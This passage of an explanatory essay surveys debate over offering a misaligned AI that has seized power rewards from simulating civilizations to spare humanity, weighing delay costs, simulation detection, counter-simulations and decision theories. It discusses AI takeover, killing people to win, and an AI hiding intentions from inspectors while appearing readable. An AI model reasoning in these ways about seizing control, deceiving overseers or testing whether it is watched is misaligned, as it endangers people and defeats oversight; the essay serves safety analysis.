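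If only one civilization in a million succeeds, 1,000 simulations bring s to 0.1%, and each AI would need an offer of about 1,000 planets. The civilization could instead run 100,000 simulations and offer about 10 planets in each. Either way, it gives away about a million planets, so adding simulations does not reduce that total if the AI simply multiplies utilities by probabilities. Matolcsi agreed when commenters pointed this out, but he would still run many simulations, in case the first AI to take over reasons less rigorously and only considers whether it is probably in one.

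### The cost of delay

If the AI spares the humans, it might lose more than the Earth. Its fastest way into space might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for launching probes, which would leave no one able to live there. If sparing the humans means starting more slowly, the AI also loses whatever it can no longer reach in time.

Distant galaxies are moving out of reach because the universe is expanding ever faster. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a light signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. A later signal would reach fewer. According to Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, about one part in five billion of the reachable region is lost each year. The region has at least 10²¹ stars, so this comes to some 200 billion stars a year.

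Ten planets can't make up for that. Assuming one useful planet per star, an AI that expected a one-year delay would accept the basic payment only if it put its chance of being in base reality below about 1 in 20 billion.

Other civilizations could increase the loss from a delay, because they might be expanding towards us and claim whatever the AI was too slow to take. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common, one would already have reached Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise claim. This estimate is a little too low if there are such civilizations on every side. When two civilizations expand at the same speed, a year's delay moves the boundary between them by about one part in 100 million of the AI's reach. The volume it claims shrinks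 by about three times that fraction, so the loss would be about three parts in 100 million.

His answer is to pay more. The simulators would see how much an AI expected to lose from the delay and commit to giving it significantly more than that. If L is the share of the universe it expects to lose, and r is the share that the simulators offer, it accepts when

r > L × (1 − s) / (s × k)

The table gives the smallest reward that would persuade an AI facing a one-year delay, using Ord's figure and then Matolcsi's. A ten-year delay would make every reward ten times as large.

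| Chance of being in a simulation (s) | Chance of payment (k) | Payment needed if no aliens are expanding | Payment needed if aliens are expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 part in 40 billion | 1 part in 810 million |
| 50% | 50% | 1 part in 2.5 billion | 1 part in 50 million |
| 10% | 50% | 1 part in 280 million | 1 part in 5.6 million |
| 1% | 10% | 1 part in 5 million | 1 part in 100,000 |

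These are payments to one simulated AI, and the civilization has to make one in every simulation where the AI complies. Matolcsi believes people would contribute a total of up to one part in ten million. If one civilization in ten succeeds and is certain to pay, offsetting a year's delay with expanding aliens takes a total of about one part in 11 million, which is just within that limit. If the AI thinks the promise has only an even chance of being kept, the total doubles and goes well over the limit.

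The delay could be much shorter than a year. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to think for some time before launching probes it might lose control of, and it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on the post, estimated the AI's likely loss from sparing humanity at between one part in a billion and one part in ten million. He thought the loss would be much higher if several AIs were competing and each feared falling behind. An AI might also prefer to have things sooner, even if it lost nothing by waiting.

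Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, argued that Matolcsi had left out a larger loss. Every extra year the AI spends on Earth adds to the risk that people will build a rival AI, or that an asteroid or some other disaster will destroy the first one. A 0.1% risk of losing everything would be an expected loss 100,000 times as large as the one Matolcsi estimated for a year's delay. The approved behaviour allows the AI to stop people from building rivals, so the strength of Habryka's objection depends largely on whether the AI can do this reliably while leaving people free.

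### Failures that Matolcsi concedes

The offer gives people little protection while the AI is still fighting for control. An AI in a hurry might find that weapons of mass destruction were the surest way to win. Suppose killing half of humanity would raise its chance of success by one percentage point. In a simulation, it might lose five planets from its reward, but in base reality it would gain an extra 1% chance of controlling 10²¹ stars. Matolcsi's deductions are too small to outweigh that gain. He thinks the AI probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that his argument wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it to win.

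Greenblatt agreed that persuading an AI to change how it takes over would require a far larger reward than persuading it to change what it does afterwards. He added that an AI in the middle of a takeover may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilizations would do. If so, the offer is least likely to influence the AI during the takeover, when it is most dangerous.

Other AIs might want things that nobody could ethically give them. Matolcsi considers this more likely than most of the other problems, because an AI that learns from human writing may well end up with strong preferences about people or animals. He would not mind if it wanted to fill its planets with rats on heroin. If it loved hunting foxes, he would offer it 30 planets instead of 10 if it hunted only robot foxes that could not suffer. But an AI that wants to control the particular people in its world would be much harder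 to satisfy, because the simulators could not let it take away the freedom of simulated people. If those people were actors with no real stake in the matter, it might lose interest. There may be no acceptable compromise with some AIs, and such an AI might destroy the Earth even if it believed it was in a simulation.

Matolcsi's own moral rules create another gap. He insists that everyone the simulators create, including the AI, must end up glad to have existed. A constantly miserable AI that knew this rule could infer that nobody like him would have simulated it, and that it was therefore free to kill everyone. He thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would accept the risk rather than abandon the rule.

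Finally, an AI might refuse to give up a planet it can see for a reward from simulators it has never met. Matolcsi guesses that an AI so uninterested in abstract arguments would struggle to carry out a complicated takeover. But he admits that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take an argument about simulations seriously. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* describes several ways an AI could come to think like this. Its programmers, sure that their own world was real, might build that belief into it, or an evolutionary process might favour AIs that always acted as though they were in base reality. Nelson called such an AI irrational, because AIs in its position would on average achieve more of their goals if they accepted that they might be in a simulation.

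## Could an AI be unsure whether it is simulated?

The simulation offer can influence an AI that has just taken over only if the AI sees a substantial chance that it is in a simulation run by someone who wants the humans spared. This chance can be below 50%. In Matolcsi's paperclip example, where the AI is offered ten planets in exchange for one, it spares the humans if it thinks a simulation with this reward is more than a tenth as likely as base reality. It can ignore simulations without a reward, because nothing it does in them gains it anything real. So an AI that gave base reality a 50% chance, a simulation with the reward 10%, and some other simulation 40% would accept the offer.

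### Anthropic capture and the counting argument

"Anthropic capture" is Bostrom's name for controlling an AI through this kind of uncertainty. "Anthropic" here refers to what you can infer from your own existence and position, not to the company. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his book, Bostrom lists anthropic capture among methods of capability control, which restrict an AI instead of giving it better goals. He also lists boxing, which means cutting the AI off from the outside world as far as possible, and tripwires, which shut it down if a test catches it crossing a line. Boxing and tripwires are no use once an AI has taken over, but anthropic capture might still work, since the AI would have no power over anything outside its simulation.

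In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) gave the usual reason for thinking that one might be in a simulation. He argued that an advanced civilization would have enormous computing power, even with only mechanisms that scientists already understand. If such civilizations used a little of that power to simulate people like their ancestors, there would be far more simulated people than original ones. Someone who couldn't tell which kind she was should then conclude that she was probably simulated. Bostrom did not claim that we are probably simulated, because perhaps almost no civilization survives long enough to run such simulations, or almost none wants to.

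The argument needs fewer assumptions when it is about an AI. Bostrom had to assume that a computer could have experiences like a human's. An AI already runs on a computer, and the simulated people around it only have to be convincing. Matolcsi would prefer them to have no inner life, or to be actors from outside the simulation.

But the count still requires the AI to treat every situation that looks like its own as equally likely to be its own. Few situations would look exactly the same, because a simulated AI would meet different people and read different books from the real one. The AI can ignore these differences only if simulators produce different kinds of history in roughly the proportions that nature does. Any particular set of people and books would then be as unlikely in base reality as in a simulation, so these details would favour neither.

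One commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* rejected the whole approach. He argued that humans are confused about this sort of reasoning and shouldn't assume that an AI will be confused in the same way and reach the same conclusion. He expected simulation arguments not to bother an AI unless somebody designed it to be bothered by them, and he thought that design would be a flaw others could exploit. His doubt is reasonable, since nobody has shown that a superintelligence would accept these arguments, but he has no better support for his confidence that it would reject them.

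### When there are infinitely many copies

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many real AIs and infinitely many simulated ones. In that case, an AI couldn't work out how likely it is to be simulated by counting them, because you could match each real AI with 1,000 simulated ones, or each simulated AI with 1,000 real ones, and never run out of either.

To get a probability, the AI has to give each situation a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, discusses a method that gives more weight to situations with shorter descriptions. A universe with simple laws counts for more than one with complicated laws. Within a universe, a moment counts for more if it takes less information to locate. Matolcsi finds the rule about universes intuitive but the rule about moments "very wacky".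 A friend of his who accepts both said that when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, it "was surely a great benefit to our souls", because such a conspicuous event makes everyone near it easier to locate.

Under this method, each extra bit (one more yes-or-no answer) needed to describe an AI halves its weight. Suppose there is one real AI and 1,000 simulated ones, and it takes 10 more bits to point to a simulated AI than to the real one. Each simulated AI then has 1/1,024 of the real one's weight, so all 1,000 together weigh slightly less than the real one. The chance of being in a simulation is about 49%, compared with 99.9% if every AI had equal weight. With 20 extra bits, it would be about 0.1%. An AI that wanted paperclips would still accept Matolcsi's ten planets at 13 extra bits, but not at 14.

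Simulated AIs might not take any extra bits to specify. Locating an AI on Earth takes a planet, a time and a place, while locating a simulated AI takes the planet where the computer stands, then a time and place in the simulation, which may not be much longer to describe. The method could even favour the simulators, who could put a single simulation somewhere very easy to describe. Matolcsi could also propose using physical planets instead, as he can't imagine why those would have less weight than Earth does now. Philosophers have not agreed on any method of weighting, so an AI could reasonably reject a 99% probability that came from simple counting. The offer requires a probability much lower than 99%, but it would still fail under a weighting that strongly favoured base reality.

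### Whether the AI could see through it

Soares has argued that people cannot make a superintelligence unsure whether it has reached the real world. He was criticizing plans to keep an AI well behaved by making it suspect it was still in training. He asks readers to imagine that some slow and rather dim aliens have a copy of their mind and are putting it through a series of nested simulations, and then asks how the copy would know when it had got out.

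In Soares's view, the real world would be the first place large enough to explain where they and the aliens had come from. It would also have far more computing power than their own minds. They could check this with experiments on fluid flow. An AI could trade shares with superhuman skill and see whether a billion human-level trades followed within a day, which its operators would find very hard to fake. The operators might instead plant false memories of checks the AI never made. To guard against that, the AI could factor a huge number and use its prime factors throughout its later thinking, so that false factors would cause errors everywhere. Soares thinks anyone who could keep up the deception as the AI grew smarter would understand the AI well enough to give it good goals, and wouldn't need to fool it.

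Matolcsi agrees that nobody could fool a superintelligence with today's technology, but the simulators he imagines are far more advanced than the AI, which has only just escaped its makers. They may have the resources of many galaxies, so they can do the calculations that a young AI on one planet might use as a check, and fill its stock markets with convincing traders. They only need to simulate distant galaxies in as much detail as the AI's telescopes can detect. The AI also can't know how much computing power exists outside the simulation, where even the laws of physics might be different.

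That deals with most of Soares's checks, but he also makes an argument about how much weight to give the simulated and unsimulated versions of a world. A world with many arbitrary rules, like that of the video game Minecraft, probably exists mainly inside computers. Our universe has such simple laws that it might exist mostly in its own right, even if somebody is also simulating it. More computing power can answer this objection only by letting the simulators run more copies.

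Another commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* argued that the simulators would have to guess what young civilizations were like, and that a perfect reasoner could tell that most of the histories they invented would never happen anywhere. Soares agreed that this would make it hard even for one superintelligence to fool another. But the commenter admitted that the argument requires the AI to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no reasoner with limited powers can do. An AI that has just taken over has limited powers, so the objection applies much more strongly to what it may become later. The simulators could also avoid guessing by watching for real civilizations that are about to lose control of an AI.

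Matolcsi also suggests, though the idea troubles him morally, that the simulators could interfere with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it always underestimated how likely humans were to keep control. An AI in base reality that arrived at a very low estimate then couldn't trust it. But an AI that can't trust its own calculations on this subject also has less reason to trust the ones that favour sparing people.

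### Simulations run by the AI

Lucius Bushnaq objected in the same discussion that "two can play this game". After winning, the AI could run its own simulations of young AIs about to take over, with just enough detail to fool them. Its earlier self would expect this and think it was probably in one of those simulations or in base reality, so it could ignore what humans wanted.

Suppose humans have a chance p of keeping control and would then run N simulations. To lower its earlier self's chance of being in a human-run simulation to p′, the AI must run about

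p × N / p′

simulations of its own. If p is 0.1%, N is a million and p′ is 1%, that comes to 100,000, a tenth of the number the humans would run. The AI needs so few because it is almost certain to win and so to run its simulations, while there is only one chance in a thousand that anybody will run the human ones.

These extra simulations make no difference to an AI that multiplies utilities by probabilities, unless somebody rewards the AIs in them. For example, an AI might think it equally likely that it is in base reality or in a simulation that rewards it for sparing the humans, and sparing them might be worth ten times as much to it as refusing. If nine-tenths of the probability moves to simulations where nobody rewards it, the value of each choice falls to a tenth, and sparing the humans is still worth ten times as much. Bushnaq's plan could succeed against an AI that considers only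 whether it is probably in a human-run simulation. Matolcsi would then lose one benefit of running many simulations, which is that they could persuade such an AI.

To change the decision of a more careful AI, the victor would have to reward simulated AIs for refusing to spare humans. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would then use most of the resources, and that humans would offer more than the AI. If base reality and a simulation that gives rewards are equally likely, refusing is worth one planet and sparing the humans is worth ten. The victor would have to offer more than nine planets to make refusal the better choice, and it would save only one. An AI that valued planets linearly wouldn't do that, but some humans would give up many planets to save the Earth. The reply is weaker for an AI that wants only to survive, because it could reward its copies by letting them keep running, which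 would take very few resources.

Bushnaq doubted that either side would need to run so many simulations. He thought a sensible AI would consider only the probability p that humans had of winning and how much they would give it if they won. If the AI gives up an amount c by leaving humanity alive, the humans who win must give it around c / p. He compared this to Alice and Bob, who might fight over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win, they might agree that Bob keeps a small share, roughly equal to his chance of winning. Bushnaq couldn't say whether humanity's share would keep it alive for an hour or a billion years. Greenblatt replied that one part in 100 million of expected resources should be enough to stop the AI from killing everyone.

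### Simulators who want something else

Beings other than humans might also try to influence an AI by simulating it. *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay by Alexey Turchin, describes Nelson's plan as an attempt to win a "measure war", in which the simulators who give their own simulations the most weight have the most influence. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's account of an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, raises a similar problem for an ideal method of prediction. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. Some of those programs may contain beings who are simulating our world and could change what happens in their simulation to influence the predictions.

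Matolcsi illustrates the danger with a story about an Oracle, an AI that always tries to predict honestly. Humans ask it whether their President will be happier in ten years if they go to war with some aliens or give in to their demands. The ordinary evidence favors fighting. But the Oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation that uses little computing power, run by beings who want to influence Oracles elsewhere and whose values are closer to the aliens'. It expects them to show it a satisfied President if it recommends surrender, so it recommends surrender. When a farmer whose planet the aliens are taking protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle, the Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed.

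An AI that had taken over might similarly conclude that other simulators mattered more than humans. Matolcsi accepts that the AI could think of so many reasons to simulate our world that it would have no idea what the simulators wanted. It might then do as it pleased, or obey someone unfriendly to us. He thinks this is unlikely, because a successful human civilization would have an obvious reason to simulate the period when it nearly lost control, and few other simulators seem as probable.

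The offer can work even if most simulators don't care whether the AI spares humans. Suppose an AI gives a 20% chance to base reality, where sparing humans would lose it one planet, 10% to simulators who give it ten planets for sparing them, and 70% to simulators who don't care. Sparing the humans has an expected gain of 1 planet and an expected loss of 0.2, so the AI accepts. Other simulators would cancel the offer only if they rewarded the AI for doing the opposite. If 8 of those 70 percentage points belonged to simulators who gave ten planets for killing everyone, the expected loss would rise to 1 planet and the AI would be indifferent.

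It is hard to see why many simulators would spend resources on that. Greenblatt guesses that living things that evolved naturally, or their descendants, control about half of all resources, and that they care a great deal about not being exterminated. They would have a common interest in rewarding AIs that spare their makers. Other simulators might want to use the Earth for something else. Soares gives the example of an AI elsewhere that offers two planets of paperclips in return for one planet of staples. A paperclip maximizer could not turn the Earth into staples and also leave it to humans, so this offer would compete with any reward for sparing them.

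The objection resembles a reply to Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that you should believe in God because you would gain an infinite reward if God existed and lose little if not. Critics answered that some other god might punish that belief, and that Pascal had given no reason to prefer one god to another. Similarly, the AI has never met its simulators and can always imagine some who demand the opposite.

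The parallel with Pascal's wager fails because the AI's reward is finite. An infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however improbable the god offering it, so a person would have to consider every god they can imagine. But ten planets offered by a very improbable simulator are worth almost nothing. The AI also has evidence about which simulators are likely, since it can study the humans around it and read what some of them have promised to do.

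Another commenter asked why humans shouldn't then try to please a "Corvid-god", since the descendants of crows might have built the first superintelligence in some other world and might reward us for being kind to crows. Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well, but he didn't expect many simulations in which crows built an industrial civilization and earned rewards for treating baboons nicely. He pointed out that no crow ever worried about losing to the primates and planned simulations to protect the losers. Some humans have made such plans because they worry about losing to AI, which gives an AI a reason to consider human simulators that we don't have to consider crow simulators.

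Matolcsi thinks he is probably in a simulation, at least while he is writing about simulations. He still makes nearly all his decisions as though he were in base reality, because what he does matters far more if the world is real. An AI could use the same argument to ignore the simulators. To influence it, the promised reward has to be large enough to outweigh the higher stakes in base reality, and the AI needs a fairly clear idea of how to earn it. Matolcsi admits that he has no clear idea what any simulators might want from him.

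### Why the AI must not look first

Matolcsi's simulators count any test of whether the world is real as a refusal, since an AI that found itself in base reality would have no reason to spare anyone. More information usually helps a decision-maker, or at worst makes no difference, so it may seem irrational for the AI to agree not to look. But that is true only when the information is free. Suppose the AI gives a 50% chance to being in a paying simulation and 50% to being in base reality, and is certain that the simulators will keep their word. Its choices have these expected values, in planets:

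- Binding itself without looking: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Refusing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Looking first: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, since it keeps the Earth if the world is real and gets nothing if it is not
- Looking first, if the simulators allowed it: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Knowing whether it is simulated would be worth half a planet to this AI, but trying to find out would lose it five planets. It therefore has good reason not to investigate if it believes the simulators would notice. If it could investigate unnoticed, it would do better to do so.

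The commenter who had dismissed simulation arguments compared the deal to a dishonest bet. If someone tosses a coin, looks at it and then invites you to bet on heads at 99 to 1, you should be suspicious, because they know the result and you don't. The simulators likewise know whether the AI is in a simulation. But the coin-tosser can choose to offer the bet only when you would lose, so the offer is evidence that you would. Matolcsi's offer is the same for every AI, real or simulated, so an AI can't use it to work out which it is. An AI in base reality loses by accepting, but it can't know that beforehand.

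It may be hard to say what counts as looking for evidence. The AI has to estimate the chance that it is in a simulation before it can decide whether to accept the offer, and that estimate depends on how likely humans were to solve alignment. One commenter thought an AI would have to commit before gathering evidence even about how intelligent humans are. Matolcsi's rules are less strict and allow ordinary thinking. An AI may need a long time to rewrite its own goals safely, and during that time it could learn by accident that its world is real. If it then decides based on what it knows, it no longer expects a reward and can keep the planet.

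## How an AI's decision theory changes its answer

An AI that accidentally learns that its world is real can expect no further reward. Whether it then stops sparing people depends on which of the main decision theories it follows.

Suppose that humans keep control in one of every five civilizations like ours, and an AI takes over in the other four. Each civilization where humans keep control runs one simulation of a takeover. An AI that has just won, and gives equal weight to every situation like its own, thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a simulation. It wants as many real paperclips as possible, and it knows about Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for sparing the Earth. For simplicity, the example assumes that the simulators are certain to honor the offer and that sparing the Earth loses the AI only one planet.

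### While the AI is unsure where it is

A causal reasoner that might be in a simulation has a reason to spare people, because if it is in one, the simulators are watching and its actions cause them to reward it or not. A shop assistant who suspects that a customer is an inspector has the same sort of reason to be polite. Sparing people is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets to the AI, and refusing is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it spares them.

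If the AI later becomes sure that it is in base reality, it gains nothing by sparing people and one planet by refusing to spare them. It will then refuse, unless it has already rewritten its code as Matolcsi requires and can no longer act on what it has learned.

An evidential reasoner also treats its choice as evidence about what other AIs do. Its simulated copies run the same program and see the same things, so if it spares people, they almost certainly do too. Out of every five civilizations, the one simulated AI earns ten planets and the four real ones lose a planet each. Sparing people is therefore evidence of a net gain, so this AI accepts as well.

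The two theories can disagree if there is only one civilization. Suppose humans had a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping control and would then have run 20 simulations. An AI that gives more weight to histories containing more AIs in its position puts its chance of being in a simulation at about 2%. A causal reasoner values sparing people at 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 planets and refusing at 0.98 planets, so it refuses. An evidential reasoner expects that if it spares people, all 20 copies will too, earning 200 planets in total. It therefore values sparing people at 0.02 × 200 = 4 planets and accepts.

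But the evidential reasoner has counted the 20 copies twice, once when estimating its chance of being in a simulation and again when adding up the payments. Before anyone knew who would win, the policy of sparing people would have been worth only 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 planets, compared with almost one planet for refusing. An evidential reasoner can avoid this mistake by not giving extra weight to histories with more copies.

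If the evidential reasoner learns that its world is real, it refuses, as the causal reasoner does. No simulated copy has the same information, so the reasoner's choice is no longer much evidence of what the copies will do.

### Paying after the facts are known

An updateless AI follows the policy that looked best before it knew where it was. In the example with five civilizations, a policy of sparing people gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets per civilization on average and loses 0.8. The AI might follow this policy even if it had proof that it is in base reality and that nobody will reward it.

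Even with proof that its world is real, an updateless AI would spare people only if the simulators rewarded that too. If they reward an AI only for what it does while unsure, an updateless AI does best by sparing people then and refusing to once it has proof. To prevent this, the simulators could examine a simulated AI's code and give the reward only if the AI would have spared people even with proof that its world was real.

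The AI's position would then match the thought experiment in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and predicts people perfectly, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you gain nothing by giving it the money now.

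Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have committed to paying by signing a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing, but you hear about it only after the coin has landed. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential reasoners keep the $100, while an updateless reasoner pays. An AI in base reality is like the person who sees tails. It gives up a planet because a civilization that doesn't exist in its world would have given it ten planets.

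To argue for paying, one of Nesov's readers suggested imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had kept the $10,000 because it predicted you would have refused. You would then wish you were someone who pays. In another version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. People who would pay in both cases always finish $9,900 ahead, while those who care only about the result they see always finish with nothing.

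Another reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet one of them, and p is the chance that it is No-mega, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better if p is below about 33%. So an updateless agent still needs to know which beings it is likely to meet, just as the AI needs to know which simulators are likely to exist.

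The AI also has to decide how much of its knowledge to set aside. Unlike the result of a coin toss, a digit of pi couldn't have been different, even if nobody has calculated it yet. Some people who would pay after a coin toss would refuse if Omega had used a digit of pi that both sides could have worked out. Humanity's failure to solve alignment might have been bad luck, or it might have followed almost inevitably from how hard the problem was and how people behave. An AI that thought the failure was almost inevitable, and would not set aside what it knew about the problem's difficulty, would see little reason to honour a bargain with people who succeeded.

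### The same theory with different goals

The AI in these examples wants paperclips in base reality. A comfortable life on the simulators' server is worth nothing to it, and having many simulated copies matters only if somebody rewards them with real planets. Soares made this point in reply to Matolcsi, arguing that only the reward, not the simulations, influences the AI's decision.

An AI that cares about its own survival would spare people even if it thought it was very unlikely to be in a simulation. In Matolcsi's scheme, it has at most a 25% chance of survival if it refuses and a 50% chance if it spares people but keeps power. Suppose that leaving people free in base reality would lower its chance of survival there by 0.1 percentage points. With a causal theory, it spares them if it puts its chance of being in a simulation above about 0.4%, compared with about 9% for the paperclip AI.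 Once it is sure that its world is real, its survival gives it no reason to spare anyone, but it gains so little by refusing that even a slight liking for humans could change its mind.

Switching this AI to evidential decision theory doesn't change its answer, because the AI doesn't care whether its copies survive. The correlation between its choice and theirs matters only to an AI that values what the copies receive.

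An AI might instead want the highest average reward across all its copies. Suppose there is one real AI and nine simulated ones, and reward runs from 0 to 1. If every copy refuses, the real one gets 1 and each simulated one gets 0.25, for an average of about 0.33. If every copy spares people, the real one gets 0.999 and each simulated one gets 0.5, for an average of about 0.55. With this goal, both a causal and an evidential reasoner would spare people.

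An updateless AI with the same goal also considers whether the nine simulations would exist if it were known to refuse. If the simulators would not have run them, only the real copy would exist and the average would be 1. The AI therefore does better by refusing, for the same reason that such agents refuse threats. Soares expects such an AI to ignore the offer. The updateless paperclip AI has no such reason to refuse, because the simulations do not use up anything it wants.

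### Soares's argument against relying on decision theory

Soares's 2022 essay addresses people who hoped that a misaligned AI would leave humanity a few stars because agents that follow logical decision theory cooperate in cases where causal reasoners would not. Soares uses "logical decision theory" for the family that includes functional and updateless decision theory. His opposition to this hope doesn't come from doubts about functional decision theory, which he and Benjamin Levinstein argue for in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

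He begins with a parable about Omicron, Omega's little sister. Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, and says that you may take either or both. She has already filled both boxes and made no prediction. A logical decision theorist takes both, since taking only the $1,000,000 would lose them $1,000. A causal reasoner who is watching is astonished, because he thought these agents always took one box. They do that in Newcomb's problem only because it makes them richer.

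Soares says the same about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A logical decision theorist cooperates with another player whose choice depends on its own. It betrays a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, unless it is in a world where most other players would punish it for doing so.

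Soares thinks that people who build a misaligned AI are in the position of the rock. To bargain with it, they would have to release it only if it would later repay them. In practice, they might look at its code, guess that it has a 50% chance of handing over half the universe, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is better than they would get from a rival's AI. Soares points out that they would release a treacherous AI on the same reasoning. Since they release the AI either way, it gets twice as many paperclips by keeping the whole universe.

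An AI that would repay people has a reason to make its thinking easy to read, but an AI that wouldn't has a reason to appear just as readable. An AI might also want to be readable only to stronger minds. In Soares's example, the AI hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't understand. It betrays people who can't find the password and cooperates with alien superintelligences that can.

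Even people who could read the AI's intentions would need to tell it exactly what they wanted in return, in the terms it thinks in. Soares thinks anyone who understood enough to do both could build an AI with good goals instead, and wouldn't need to bargain with it.

Asking the AI for less doesn't help if the humans' decision never depended on the AI's. A single star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of what the AI could reach, so the AI might give up that much if it saw even a tiny chance that doing so had affected its release. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become certain enough to put that chance below one in 10²⁴. It would need about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses all landing heads, and it could study the people who released it and see that they had never looked in the right place.

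Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hopes Soares was attacking. In an old discussion of the prisoner's dilemma, Yudkowsky had said that smart players should cooperate because less smart ones would predict their choice. Dai took this to imply that humans could cooperate with a superintelligence by building it and trusting it to treat them well. Yudkowsky replied that he doubted he had ever called such agents friendly. He said they coordinate well with each other "and not so with us".

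Yudkowsky explained that by "less smart" players he had meant players that could still simulate the others faithfully. He said he hadn't realized they were discussing humans, and apologized for the possible misunderstanding. Dai replied that the old thread had used Dai as an example. They disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant 15 years earlier, but neither claimed that people today can predict a superintelligence well enough to bargain with it.

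This makes Soares's argument convincing against a deal between an AI and the people who release it. The argument is much weaker against the simulation offer, in which a different civilization that succeeded and has superintelligent help predicts the AI's behavior and rewards it. Greenblatt also objected that much of the essay argues that people won't get half the universe, when the more plausible hope is that an AI would devote a millionth of its resources or less to them.

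### Is it irrational to pay?

Many philosophers think that an agent who knows all the relevant facts should choose the option that is best for it. William MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and objects that functional decision theory violates it. In his best-known example, you must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you painfully, and the right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory tells you to take the left box, even though you can see the bomb.

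Defenders reply that someone with a policy of taking the left box would almost never find a bomb in it. This person saves $100 nearly every time, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of a horrible death. A critic can agree that the policy is good to have and still think that following it is irrational once the bomb is in front of you.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), who had reviewed a paper on functional decision theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory is wrong. In one of his cases, a person is deciding whether to have children. They know that having children would make them miserable, but they would rather live in misery than not exist. They also believe their father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. Under the theory, they should have children, because otherwise their father might not have had any. Schwarz finds this absurd,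 since the person already exists.

One commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepted that conclusion, arguing that agents who reason this way do better on average. But which agents do better depends on the situations they face. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory* describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes in the theory. A reader answered that you can invent such a punishment for believers in any theory, so such problems are unfair tests. Defenders want to compare theories only on problems where the outcome depends on what an agent would choose, not on which theory it uses to choose. Critics can accept that restriction and still reject the theory's advice about the bomb.

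MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory is deeply indeterminate, because it requires an agent to know which other systems are running the same decision function, and there may be no precise answer. This is hardly a problem when simulators run an exact copy of the AI on the same inputs, but it is more serious if they predict the AI's choice from a rough model of how such systems tend to think.

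Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decision theory, raised a different objection in the discussion of Matolcsi's post. He cares only about the real world and thinks it would be a mistake to act as though he cared about worlds that might have existed. He thinks the usual argument for doing so assumes that your later choices should fit your earlier plans, and he sees no independent reason to accept that assumption. Dai was puzzled that anyone with this view would ever want to bind their later self, who knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni replied that the later self has different incentives because of what it has learned. Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he still thinks it is better than any other specific theory he knows.

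For people hoping that an AI will spare them, what the AI would do matters more than whether its choice is rational. If the AI reasons as MacAskill or DiGiovanni does, the offer can influence it only until it learns that its world is real.

### The first AI to win

Matolcsi thought commenters on his post were "weirdly overconfident" that the first AI to take over would be an updateless maximizer of expected utility. He saw a decent chance that it would follow something like causal decision theory, which he considers very common among humans. One commenter disagreed, pointing to how people respond to threats. An AI could also take over without settling on a decision theory, just as people run governments without one.

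Matolcsi would run real simulations so that the offer also reaches AIs that use causal decision theory. Greenblatt argued that accurately predicting an AI's choice would be enough if the AI has an evidential or updateless theory and a goal that keeps benefiting from more resources. A causal reasoner has no reason to care about a prediction unless it thinks its own act might affect the payment, and the chance of being in a simulation gives it a reason to think so. Matolcsi expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the payments.

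He admits that a causal AI might eventually lose a great deal to other simulators making demands, but he thinks it would probably consider human simulators first and might have spared people by then. Soares objected that hoping for an AI with exactly the right flaw is no more useful than hoping for an aligned one. His objection applies to plans that need the AI to be swayed by the sheer number of simulations, but not to the ten-planet offer. Under all three theories, a paperclip AI that is unsure whether it is in a simulation should accept that offer if the chance of a simulation is high enough.

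The table shows how different AIs would respond to a certain payment. The paperclip rows use the ten-planet offer, and the other rows use the examples given for their goals.

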